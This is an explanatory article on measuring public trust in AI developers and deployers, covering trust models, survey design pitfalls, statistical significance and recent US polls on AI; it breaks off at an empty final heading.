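# Public trust in AI developers and deployers: how to measure it, what distrust does, and how trust is earned

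## What it means to trust an AI developer or deployer

Public trust in AI developers and deployers is people's willingness to depend on the organizations behind AI. Developers build AI models or systems. A deployer is a company or public agency that uses an AI system on people or for them, and some firms are both. The subject draws on psychology, philosophy and political science. A common worry is that people who distrust these organizations will avoid AI, oppose it politically or, at worst, turn to violence.

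Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio uses Abridge AI, software that records what doctors and families say in the exam room and transcribes it. Hospitals in Cleveland say that such "AI scribes" give doctors more time with patients, according to Hack (2026), in *What AI scribes mean for Cleveland patients*. The Dayton hospital now faces a class action, which Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, describes. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital let the software's vendor take recordings offsite and use them to improve its products. A parent in that exam room has at least four separate things to trust or not:

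- the system: whether the software writes down what people actually said;
- the developer: whether the vendor keeps the recordings safe and uses them only as agreed;
- the deployer: whether the hospital chose the tool with care, checks its notes and holds the vendor to its terms;
- the regulator, with the courts behind it: whether anyone will notice and act if the others fail.

An AI tool can work well even if the provider using it does not deserve trust. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a suit claiming that health-care providers' use of AI breaks Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The plaintiffs could be right even if every transcript were perfect. The law is unsettled, and in Washington a judge likened exam-room audio to a doctor's handwritten notes and found that patients have no right to the recordings (American Medical Association, *Patients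 don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, 2026). A patient without the recording cannot check the note against it, so she depends on the hospital a little more. Patients' worries concern all four objects of trust. *AI and Patient Trust in Health Care* (Jackson, 2026) comments on a review of interview studies in which patients raised concerns about opaque systems, data security, the accountability of health systems and regulation.

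Trust in one party can depend on trust in another. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, suggests that trust in a diagnostic AI may come partly from trust in the health care system around it. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 Chinese users, a sample skewed towards young students. Those with more trust in institutions felt more emotional trust in DeepSeek, a Chinese model, relative to ChatGPT.

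But trust in AI does not always follow trust in public institutions. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026), in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, compared Denmark and Romania. Danes' trust in government, parliament and the legal system is 28 to 45 percentage points higher, yet Romanians trust AI at least as much. In the global survey behind that comparison, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, trust in AI was most closely associated with confidence in the governance of AI in particular. So a survey question about "trust in AI" that names no party could be measuring trust in any of the four. Nong and Platt (2025), in *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence*, named the party when they asked US adults whether they trusted their own health systems to use AI responsibly and to protect them from harm.

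### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The most influential definition of trust comes from management research. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as a willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person trusting expects the other party to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can check on it or control it. Trust in this sense is a state of mind that comes before any risky act, and it requires that the person trusting has something to lose. Predictability alone is not enough, since employees don't trust a boss because he always punishes people who bring him bad news.

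On this model, people judge a party's trustworthiness, that is, whether it deserves trust, on three grounds.

Ability is skill within a particular domain. A developer may build an excellent model but be careless with stored data. A hospital may be very good at surgery but have nobody on staff who can test a transcription tool. Ability in one domain is weak evidence of ability in another, which is easy to forget when a company's products are impressive.

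Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the trustor good, apart from its own profit. Mayer and colleagues have in mind something like a mentor who helps a junior colleague without obligation or reward. This is hard to apply to a company with millions of customers it has never met. The nearest equivalent is probably a choice that costs the company money and protects the people affected. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* describes a lawsuit that accuses the insurer UnitedHealthcare of the opposite. Families of two elderly patients who died allege that the insurer denied care using a tool that was wrong 90% of the time, and that it kept the tool because it knew only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. A more accurate tool would address the complaint about ability, but not the complaint about benevolence, which concerns the insurer's motive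 for keeping the tool.

Integrity means that the party keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A firm that openly pursued profit above all else would be consistent, but people who reject that principle would not think it had integrity. The test for an AI developer is whether it keeps its published promises on safety and privacy when doing so is expensive. The Dayton complaint is mostly about integrity, since it concerns where recordings went and for what purpose.

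A serious lack of any one of the three can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues don't specify how low each can be. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have only reputation to go on, and that benevolence matters more as the parties deal with each other. They offered this as a proposition to test, and it concerned individuals. If it also holds for companies, most people will judge AI developers by reports of kept and broken promises, because they remain at that early stage with them.

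The model has a fourth element, the propensity to trust, which is a person's general readiness to trust anyone. It matters for surveys because a low score may reflect the respondent's propensity more than anything about the company. The model was also built to describe trust between two individuals inside an organization.

The definition deliberately excludes trust as a wider social phenomenon, so applying it to the public's trust in a corporation stretches it. Applying it to software would stretch it further, because the definition requires a party that people see as acting by its own will.

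### Distrust, use and acceptance

A parent who has never heard of Abridge neither trusts nor distrusts it. Distrust is the expectation that a party will act badly. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that trust lets people put bad outcomes out of mind and take the risk, while distrust keeps those outcomes in view and prompts people to protect themselves. A distrustful parent refuses the recording, while one with low trust asks a few questions.

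Psychologists disagree about whether trust and distrust are two dimensions or two ends of one scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate the AI on the field's most common trust questionnaire, which has seven positively worded items and five negatively worded ones. Treating all twelve items as one measure fit the answers poorly, but treating trust and distrust as separate measures fit them acceptably. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) lists similar splits in online banking and shopping.

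*Distrust in (X)AI* (2023) raises the possibility that the split between trust and distrust is an artifact. Schoorman, who helped develop the 1995 model, and his colleagues had objected that researchers were just reversing the wording of trust questions and calling the result distrust. People may respond differently to negative wording whatever the topic, and that alone could produce a second factor. The experiment does not rule this out. But even on a single scale, people with no expectations would be in the middle and people who expect harm would be at the bottom, so an analyst who groups them together will overcount likely opponents.

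Use is what people do with AI, whatever they think of it. Acceptance is approving of or tolerating AI, either in society or when it is used on oneself. Studies define these terms differently (Biały and colleagues use "acceptance" to mean willingness to use AI), so their figures may not be comparable. People can use AI they do not trust. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when an outside power would punish bad behaviour, when little is at stake, or when there is no alternative. An employee whose manager requires a chatbot has no alternative, and neither does a parent whose only nearby children's hospital uses AI.

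Others do not know that AI is being used. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey of 313 patients in an urban health system that serves poorer people. Although 84% were familiar with commercial AI, fewer than half knew that AI is used in medical decision support. Patients who are unaware of the software cannot be said to trust it, and their lack of concern does not show that they accept it.

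People in one country can also use AI more than people in another but trust it less. Lucau and colleagues report that in 2025, 48.4% of Danes and 17.8% of Romanians had used generative AI in the previous three months, while average trust in AI was 3.8 in Denmark and 4.1 in Romania on a seven-point scale. But the gap in use depends on the source. In the KPMG survey, which covered AI of any kind and drew its Romanian sample heavily from graduates, slightly more Romanians than Danes were regular or semi-regular users. National averages also cannot show whether individuals who trust AI more use it more, or whether trust causes the use.

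### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* (2013), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. Even if distrust does harm, she calls simply raising trust a stupid aim. Her example is Bernard Madoff, whose investors lost their savings because they trusted him too much.

O'Neill's argument starts from how people place trust in ordinary life. Sensible people asked whether they trust schoolteachers would reply "to do what?" and then "some of them". They might trust a particular teacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus. Polls reduce these judgements to a general attitude towards a whole profession. O'Neill adds in her lecture on audit, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, that such attitudes are detached from evidence and so are no guide to who deserves trust. Finding out who deserves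 it is much harder, because untrustworthy people have every reason to hide that they are untrustworthy.

So an organization cannot rebuild trust itself, because other people decide whether to trust it. It can be competent, honest and reliable, and give outsiders evidence of this that they can use. O'Neill likes the shop that takes back her socks without asking questions, because it gives her a reason to believe it by making itself vulnerable to her. An AI company might do something similar by making a promise that it would face serious consequences for breaking. Paperwork is a poor substitute because, in O'Neill's view, accountability systems often distract people from their work and produce reports that the public cannot judge.

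O'Neill is inconsistent about whether trust has fallen. In the lecture she says polls generally show a decline over decades of stricter accountability, but in the talk she finds little evidence of one. Her main argument needs neither claim. A patient can use it to decide whether to trust, but someone forecasting refusals or protests has to know what people believe, including when they are wrong. Mistaken distrust of the MMR vaccine, O'Neill's own example, still led parents to risk measles. Attitudes and trustworthiness therefore need to be measured separately.

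Overtrust, which means trusting a system or organization more than it deserves, is also a failure. In the usual vocabulary, set out by Scharowski and colleagues, trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to over-reliance, as when a doctor signs an AI-written note without reading it. Too little leads to disuse, as when the doctor throws out accurate notes and retypes them. When a system is bad, active distrust is the right response. The same holds for organizations, and a speaker in the British Academy's *Trust in Public Life*, a 2008 panel discussion, called moderate suspicion healthy when dealing with power. A publicity campaign that raised trust in a careless company would make matters worse, even though the company's poll numbers would improve.

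### From distrust to instability: a chain of claims

The case for worrying about distrust usually runs through several steps, and each is a claim to test.

1. *Distrust lowers use.* It may. But people may also use AI because it is useful or compulsory, and non-users may distrust it because they have no experience of it, in which case the arrow points the other way.
2. *Distrust produces political opposition.* The strong form of this opposition is backlash, meaning organized or political action against AI, its makers or its infrastructure. A rival explanation is plain interest. Somebody who expects to lose a job, or who does not want a data center next door, can oppose AI while believing every word the company says.
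3. *Opposition leads to instability.* Most political opposition to anything ends in a vote, a ruling or a compromise. This step needs some account of why AI would be different, or of what else has to go wrong.

A correlation between neighbouring steps does not prove that one causes the other, because a third factor, such as a general suspicion of elites, could drive both. Researchers can partly address this with a survey experiment, in which they randomly give respondents different information or questions and compare their answers. This can show whether a change in trust shifts stated opinions, but not whether anyone will protest. High use does not prove that the steps are unconnected, either. Mayer and colleagues quote the social scientist Diego Gambetta's warning that coercion may secure cooperation in particular acts and make betrayal more likely in others.

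The last step also depends on what counts as instability. Social stability here means that people settle conflicts over AI through institutions and without violence. The Dayton lawsuit is a conflict, but it is also an example of stability, because the families took their complaint to a court. Petitions, boycotts, lawful strikes, peaceful marches and election campaigns against AI are also compatible with stability, however much they cost the companies.

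Instability begins when many people stop accepting that courts, regulators or elected bodies have the right to settle such disputes. This loss of legitimacy is hard to observe directly. A low approval rating doesn't establish it, since people often obey institutions they dislike. Widespread defiance of rulings is better evidence. Threats, sabotage of equipment and arson come later, followed by attacks on people. A single attack is a serious crime but does not by itself make a society unstable. Stronger signs of instability would be repeated attacks, organization among the attackers and public approval of them. Threats count even when nobody carries them out, because officials may refuse a permit out of fear, which ends the dispute without any institution having settled it.

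## How to measure trust and test whether it has changed

Testing whether distrust lowers use or increases opposition requires a measure that changes when trust does and not otherwise. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies and found too few validated measures and too few high-quality tracking studies. It also warns that results depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing.

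### Name the party and the task

Changing only the party named in a trust question can change the result substantially. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a May 2026 survey in which the polling firm Morning Consult asked 1,048 US adults whom they trusted to use AI responsibly. Net trust, the share who trust minus the share who don't, was -14 for "AI companies", -1 for health-care providers and hospitals, and -28 for the federal government. Using the figure for AI companies to describe hospitals would therefore understate net trust by 13 points.

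Morning Consult also tracks ten AI brands by name, and their net trust averaged +8.5 in April 2026, more than 20 points above the figure for "AI companies". But the brand question is about trust in each brand "to do the right thing", so both the party and the task differ between the two questions, and we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Asking whether people trust a company to do "the right thing" hardly specifies a task. A question that names both the company and the task might read: "How much, if at all, do you trust the company that makes your hospital's note-taking software to keep recordings of your appointments private?" The question also has to use ordinary words. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at Pew Research Center, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that her team would not put "algorithmic bias" in a question, and that even "patterns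 in data" would puzzle many people. If respondents can't picture the task, many will say "not sure" or repeat their general opinion of the company.

Combining several tasks in one score causes a different problem, because people with different views can get the same score. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI companies with three questions, which ask about trust in the companies generally, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions. On the last two, "no" scores 1, "not sure" scores 4 and "yes" scores 7. Somebody who is certain that the companies can control AI but put profits first averages 4 on those two questions, and so does somebody who has no idea about either. The first person may well be an opponent, and reporting each question separately would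 show the difference between them.

### One question or a scale

A single question is cheap, and pollsters can repeat it unchanged for years. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared one question with two validated questionnaires on trust in robots, using a COVID-19 triage scenario, and found that all three were equally sensitive to changes in trust. Scharowski and colleagues generally advise against single questions, because one question covers a complex idea poorly and few researchers check its quality. (They used one themselves, to ask how risky their videos looked.)

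Which is better depends on the purpose, and the reason is reliability, the consistency of a measure's results. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* questions whose answers correlate with one another at an average of *r*, it is roughly

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Scharowski and colleagues found an alpha of 0.94 for the seven trust items in their questionnaire and 0.88 for the five distrust items. An alpha of 0.94 from seven items implies an average correlation between items of about 0.69, which is also roughly the reliability of a single item. Random noise in individual answers mostly cancels out in a national average, so one question may be enough to track a trend. But the same noise lowers the measured correlation between trust and other variables. If the true correlation between trust and AI use were 0.50, the measured correlation would be about 0.42 with a single item (0.50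 × √0.69) and 0.48 with the full scale, assuming use was measured perfectly. A full scale is therefore more important for estimating the effect of distrust on use than for tracking a trend.

A high alpha does not show that the questions measure trust, because questions about liking a company could score just as well. Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what its designers intended. One way to check it is to vary trustworthiness and see whether the scores change too. Scharowski and colleagues compared working AIs with failing ones, including a chatbot that said 50 is bigger than 5,000. Whether the AI worked accounted for about 45% of the variation in trust scores. The scores also correlated strongly (0.85) with another trust questionnaire and only moderately (0.41) with positive mood, as they should if they measure more than mood.

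A scale can also show which distinctions people make. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) used an eleven-item Trust in AI Scale, built partly on Mayer and colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity, to measure trust in AI systems presented as coming from different countries. One item reads "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable." Answers on benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.966, so the paper merged the two into "human-like trust" and scored competence separately as "functionality trust". Both scores had alphas of about 0.95. People may be unable to tell goodwill from honesty in a system they have just encountered. They might do better with a company that has a record of broken promises, so a survey about a developer should still ask about both and merge them only if the answers are highly correlated.

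Most published scales measure trust in AI systems. Replacing "the AI" with a company's name can change what the items measure. By one estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, researchers alter the questionnaire they use in more than half of publications, and they rarely retest it. A pilot survey with the new wording is worth its cost.

### Comparing countries

A lower average in one country may reflect lower trust, a harsher translation or a national habit of avoiding the top of the scale. Statisticians check for this with tests of "measurement invariance", which come in increasing strictness:

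- configural: the same questions group together in every country;
- metric: a given difference in trust shifts the answers to each question equally everywhere, which allows comparisons of correlations;
- scalar: people with equal trust give equal answers wherever they live, which allows comparisons of averages.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey on military AI, passed the metric test. Its overall measure of support failed the scalar test, so the researchers rely on correlations within countries and advise caution about the averages.

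Researchers disagree about how much a failed scalar test distorts comparisons. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalyzed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions to a 12-item measure of trust in scientists that had failed the test. After a statistical correction, 62 of the 68 changed rank, typically by three places and at most by 15. But the correction worked for only two of the measure's four dimensions, and dropping the other two had already changed the rank of 62 countries and regions. Correcting the remaining items changed the rank of 36, typically by one place, so the choice of questions mattered more than the correction. Bratt, in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, is even less concerned. Across 39 countries in the European Social Survey, simple averages of social and political trust were practically indistinguishable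 from scores calculated with factor analysis.

A wide gap in trust between countries is probably real, but the difference between 12th and 15th place means little. A survey about government AI would do better to name the tax office or the benefits agency than to ask about the "civil service", which Breustedt found to be an ambiguous item in studies of political trust across democracies.

### Choose the answers on offer

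In an experiment in the United States and Australia, Pew Research Center asked people how much confidence they had in world leaders and offered only half of them the answer "Never heard of this person". Among Americans not offered that answer, 34% had some confidence in India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and 42% had not too much. Among those offered it, these shares were 14 and 17 points lower, while the shares with a lot of confidence or none at all were almost the same. Many of the milder answers evidently came from people with no opinion. If a pollster added "not sure" to a trust question between two surveys, the share answering "some trust" could fall by as much without anyone changing their mind.

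The level of distrust also depends on the denominator. In Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026, 80% of US adults had no opinion of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, and 11% distrusted it. That 11% is 55% of those who gave an opinion. Laughlin's ranking of distrusted brands counts only people who are aware of the brand, which puts distrust of xAI at 37%. All three percentages are correct, so anyone who reports only one should state its denominator.

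A middle option can also hide people who have no opinion. *Middle alternatives revisited* explains that question designers suspect it also attracts people who lean one way but don't want to make the effort of deciding. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, when the other options were more harm or more good. YouGov (2026) offered five answers, from entirely positive to entirely negative effects on society, and 27% chose the middle one. Because the wording and the number of options differed, treating these two results as a trend would mistake a change in the questionnaire for a change in opinion.

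The case for offering a "don't know" option seems strong in surveys about AI companies, because many people have barely heard of them. The traditional objection is that the option shrinks the usable sample without improving the answers. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* disputes this with a US experiment in which the option changed the overall estimates, and argues that it also affects the gaps between better- and less-informed groups. Published results should therefore include the share of people who chose "don't know". Yam compares unsure respondents, such as the third of US adults who told Pew they weren't sure whether AI would benefit or harm them, to undecided voters.

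### Draw the sample

A probability sample starts from a list of nearly everyone, such as all US home addresses, and selects people at random. An opt-in panel takes volunteers and usually rewards them for each survey. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* covers three samples of each kind, 29,937 adults in all, who answered the same questions in 2021. It compares their answers with 28 facts known from government data. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the opt-in error was 11.2 points.

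Much of that error seems to come from "bogus respondents", who click through for the reward and tend to say yes. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults answered yes to at least ten of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels. Such people would inflate survey estimates of both trust and sabotage. In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Pew Research Center acknowledges that opt-in polls can give similar results to probability polls for the opinions of all adults, but lists support for political violence among the rare attitudes they have got wrong. Pew runs a probability panel, so it has a stake in the comparison. In its own results, though, all three probability panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, because they contain too many politically engaged people.

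AI-written answers are a newer threat to survey data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a company in the survey business, paid for the study and has not let outsiders examine its detector. The lead author, a Prolific employee, does not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

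Opt-in samples are still useful for survey experiments, which compare groups randomly assigned from the same pool. In a poll meant to describe the public, warning signs of unreliable data include impossible combinations of answers and sudden jumps in results among young people.

### Watch what people do

Trust means accepting a risk, but people answer surveys with nothing at stake. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) concludes that survey answers can never fully capture trust as Mayer and colleagues define it. Laboratory studies don't necessarily solve this problem. A review, *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found that experiments often fail to combine vulnerability, positive expectations and attitude, so some may be measuring something other than trust.

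Data opt-outs are choices with real consequences. A hospital can count the patients who refuse a recording, and a developer can count the customers who withhold their data from training. But the count depends on the default setting and on whether people notice the choice, so a very low opt-out rate may just mean that the button is hard to find. Choices between providers are better evidence of trust when researchers offer two similar services and randomly vary who runs them or what happens to the data. In an ordinary market, people also switch because of price, or stay because moving their records is a nuisance.

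Researchers can measure how much a concern matters to people by how much they would pay to address it. They might ask for the most a person would pay for a version of an app that deletes recordings, then draw a price at random and sell at that price if it is below the stated maximum. The person gains nothing by overstating or understating that maximum. Richer people can pay more, though, so the amounts reflect income as well as distrust.

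To measure reliance on advice, researchers let someone answer a question, show them the AI's answer and record whether they switch to it. Researchers should count switches to right answers and to wrong ones separately, since following wrong advice is a sign of overtrust. In programming, the equivalent measure is the share of the AI's code suggestions that a developer accepts. *On the Need to Rethink Trust* describes a dashboard that showed people their own acceptance rate for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, and helped them match their expectations to its ability.

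These behaviors can diverge from stated trust because people act for other reasons, such as convenience or a manager's orders. They may also reflect trust in a different party. Someone can sensibly accept a code suggestion because they have confidence in the system, yet refuse to share the code because they doubt the developer. Frequent use is therefore weak evidence of trust. In Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), 72% of Americans supported pausing or slowing AI development, as did 78% of the most frequent users.

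Trust and behavior need separate scores, because an index that combined them could not show whether trust leads to use. *From tools to thieves* (2025) has a three-item trust index and separate questions on willingness to rely on AI and share data with it.

### Is a 4-point drop real?

Suppose that a poll of 1,000 people finds 31% trusting AI companies, and a year later a poll of 1,000 other people finds 27%. Even if nothing had changed, two random samples would rarely agree exactly. The standard error gives the typical size of such chance differences:

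√(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,000) ≈ 0.020, or 2 percentage points

The drop is 1.97 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. But the results are rounded. If the unrounded figures were 30.6% and 27.4%, the drop would be only 1.6 standard errors, which is below the threshold.

Real polls are less precise than this formula implies, because pollsters weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and other features of the design multiply the variance, compared with a simple random sample of the same size. Readers can often calculate it from the reported margin of error. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is at most 0.98/√*n*, or 2.2 points for the 2,064 adults polled by CBS News (2026). CBS News reports 2.7 points, so its design effect is about 1.6.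 HarrisX's *Forbes Tracking 5.6.2026* (2026) reports 1.93 points for 2,569 adults, which matches the simple formula even though HarrisX weighted its results, so a narrow margin may only mean that the pollster ignored the weighting when calculating it.

The table shows how the same 4-point drop looks under different designs.

| Design | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the drop (points) |
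|---|---|---|
| Two separate polls of 1,000, no design effect | 2.0 | 0.0 to 8.0 |
| Two separate polls of 1,000, design effect 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 to 9.0 |
| The same 1,000 people twice, answers correlated at 0.6, design effect 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 7.2 |
| Two separate polls of 3,200, design effect 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 6.8 |

The percentages in the example come from Gallup's surveys with Bentley University, which found that 31% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly in 2025 and 27% in 2026. The evidence for a drop is stronger in the actual surveys than in the example because their samples were larger. Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults, and the 2025 survey had more than 3,000, according to Bentley University. The margin of error that Bentley-Gallup published for 2023 implies a design effect of about 1.8. If that still holds, the standard error of the drop is about 1.5 points,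 and the drop is roughly 2.6 times its standard error.

This arithmetic doesn't account for a biased sample. A constant bias cancels out when an analyst subtracts one poll from the next, so an opt-in poll can track a trend fairly well even if it gets the level wrong. The bias stops cancelling out if the pollster changes the company that supplies its respondents.

### Test whether an action changed trust

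Confirming that trust has dropped does not establish the cause. Laughlin reports that average net trust in AI brands fell from 12.1 in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026, and notes that the downturn coincided with headlines about layoffs and chatbot incidents. Those headlines may well explain the drop, but they reached the whole country, so there is no unexposed group for comparison.

An organization testing its own action can use the best design, which is to assign the action at random, so that people who get it and people who don't otherwise differ only by chance. Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether letting patients replay their recordings raises trust in the hospital. Assigning the policy to individual patients gives the most precision, but patients talk to one another and staff may find two sets of rules unworkable, so the hospital group might assign it to whole clinics instead.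 Patients at the same clinic tend to give similar answers, which multiplies the required sample by a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients surveyed per clinic and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With 50 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the study needs about twice as many patients as it would if it assigned them individually.

If random assignment is impossible, the next best option is a comparison group. If trust rises from 40% to 46% at hospitals with a new policy, and from 41% to 44% at similar hospitals without it, the estimated effect is 3 points. This assumes that trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, and several earlier surveys would help to show whether it usually does. The estimate combines four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If each percentage comes from 1,000 different patients,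 the standard error of the estimate is about 3 points, so a 3-point effect would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

Interviewing the same people before and after makes the estimate more precise, as the table shows, and reveals who changed their minds. But some people drop out, and distrustful patients may drop out first. Being interviewed can also make people think harder about the subject, so the comparison group needs the same number of interviews.

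The sample size has to be settled before the study begins. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from proportion *p*₁ to *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For 31% and 27%, this gives about 2,000 people per group, or 3,200 with a design effect of 1.6. Detecting a 2-point drop from 31% takes about 8,200 per group, before any design effect. With only 1,000 per group and no design effect, a study would miss a true 4-point effect about half the time. A finding of "no significant change" in a small trial is therefore poor evidence that the action failed.

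The study should also check whether any new trust is deserved. It could adapt the design of Scharowski and colleagues, who paired a working AI with a failing one. Researchers could show every respondent a record of either kept or broken privacy promises, and show only some of them the hospital's explanation of its safeguards. A useful explanation would raise trust in the hospital that kept its promises but not in the one that broke them. If it raised trust equally in both, it would be persuading people without helping them judge which hospital deserves trust.

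## How to read the current surveys

In polls from late 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who trust AI or the companies behind it ranges from 8% to 64%. Most of that spread comes from differences in the questions.

The AI developer Anthropic (2026) had the polling firm YouGov ask Americans whom they trust to make decisions about the development and use of AI, and 15% trusted AI companies, one of the lowest figures in the current surveys. Gallup's 27% is for businesses of every kind, most of which only use AI. The question in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) covers both US companies that develop AI and those that use it. YouGov (2026), in a poll for The Economist, and Laughlin, in Morning Consult's survey, asked how much people trust AI, without naming a party or a task.

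| Survey | Dates and sample | Trust in whom, to do what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nov. 1–Dec. 11, 2025; 51,993 people aged 16 and over | AI companies, to make decisions about developing and using AI | 15% |
| Gallup | May 4–11, 2026; 3,270 adults | Businesses, to use AI responsibly | 27% "a lot" or "some" |
| Pew Research Center | Feb. 17–23, 2026; 5,119 adults | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 8% "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence; 33% if "some" counts |
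| YouGov | Feb. 13–16, 2026; US adults | AI | 35% at least "a fair amount" |
| Laughlin | May 6, 2026; 1,048 adults | AI | 37% "a lot" or "some"; 64% if "a little" counts |

Anthropic's question measures the most demanding kind of trust. Someone might expect a bank to use AI responsibly while regulators watch it, and still not want AI companies to decide how the technology develops for everyone.

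How a pollster groups the answers matters nearly as much. In Laughlin's figures, 64% trust AI at least a little, and 63% trust it only a little or not at all. The 27% who answered "a little" count in both groups. Pew's result can likewise be 8% or 33%, depending on whether "some" confidence counts as trust.

Anthropic gives a margin of error of 0.6 points, but that covers only sampling error. YouGov's panel is opt-in, so the true figure could easily be 10% or 20%. The very large sample was useful for comparing states. Anthropic has a stake in the subject, though it had little to gain from such an unflattering result.

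Low trust also differs from distrust. Laughlin's respondents saw a list of statements about US AI companies. 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run them, so about 60% or more agreed with neither. In Pew's survey, 21% had no confidence at all in US companies.

### Worry about AI

Since 2021, Pew has asked whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The question measures how people feel about AI and doesn't mention any company. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were mainly concerned, up from 37% in November 2021, and 9% were mainly excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

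Nearly all of the rise happened between 2022 and 2023, when the share went from 38% to 52%. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, which fits the timing. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that the 2021 question was about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a definition. He mentions that wording only for 2021, and the share barely changed between 2021 and 2022, so the new wording probably did not cause the jump.

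Roser compares five surveys, all with random samples, and in every one more people were negative than positive. The size of the gap varies enormously:

- Pew, June 2026: 52% more concerned, 9% more excited;
- Gallup, May 2026: 39% more harm than good, 9% more good than harm;
- Quinnipiac University, March 2026, 1,397 adults by telephone: 55% more harm, 34% more good;
- Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post, October 2026, 2,545 adults: 57% bad for society, 42% good.

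(The fifth is from the Annenberg Public Policy Center.) Negative views outnumber positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.4 to one in the Ipsos poll. Pew and Gallup offer a middle answer, which 37% of Pew's respondents and 52% of Gallup's chose. Quinnipiac's question is similar to Gallup's but has no middle answer. Its positive share was 25 points higher than Gallup's, and its negative share was 16 points higher. The surveys also differ in date and method, but many people in the middle evidently lean positive when they have to choose, so Pew's ratio is a poor guide to how Americans would vote on AI.

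Questions about extinction vary even more. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes the Ipsos poll, in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. In Laughlin's survey, 20% agreed that AI companies' products pose a real risk of ending human civilization. These results do not conflict, because a person can be somewhat concerned about an outcome they think unlikely.

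People are less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. The Ipsos poll found that 50% thought AI was good for them personally, 8 points more than the share who thought it was good for society. Pew found a similar difference in February: 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 31% expected a negative effect on themselves.

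Two polls agree closely on the pace of AI. In Pew's February survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, 64% answered "too fast", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Neither pace question measures trust, because some people who want AI to slow down may think the companies are honest but the technology is too hard to control.

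### Has trust in companies fallen?

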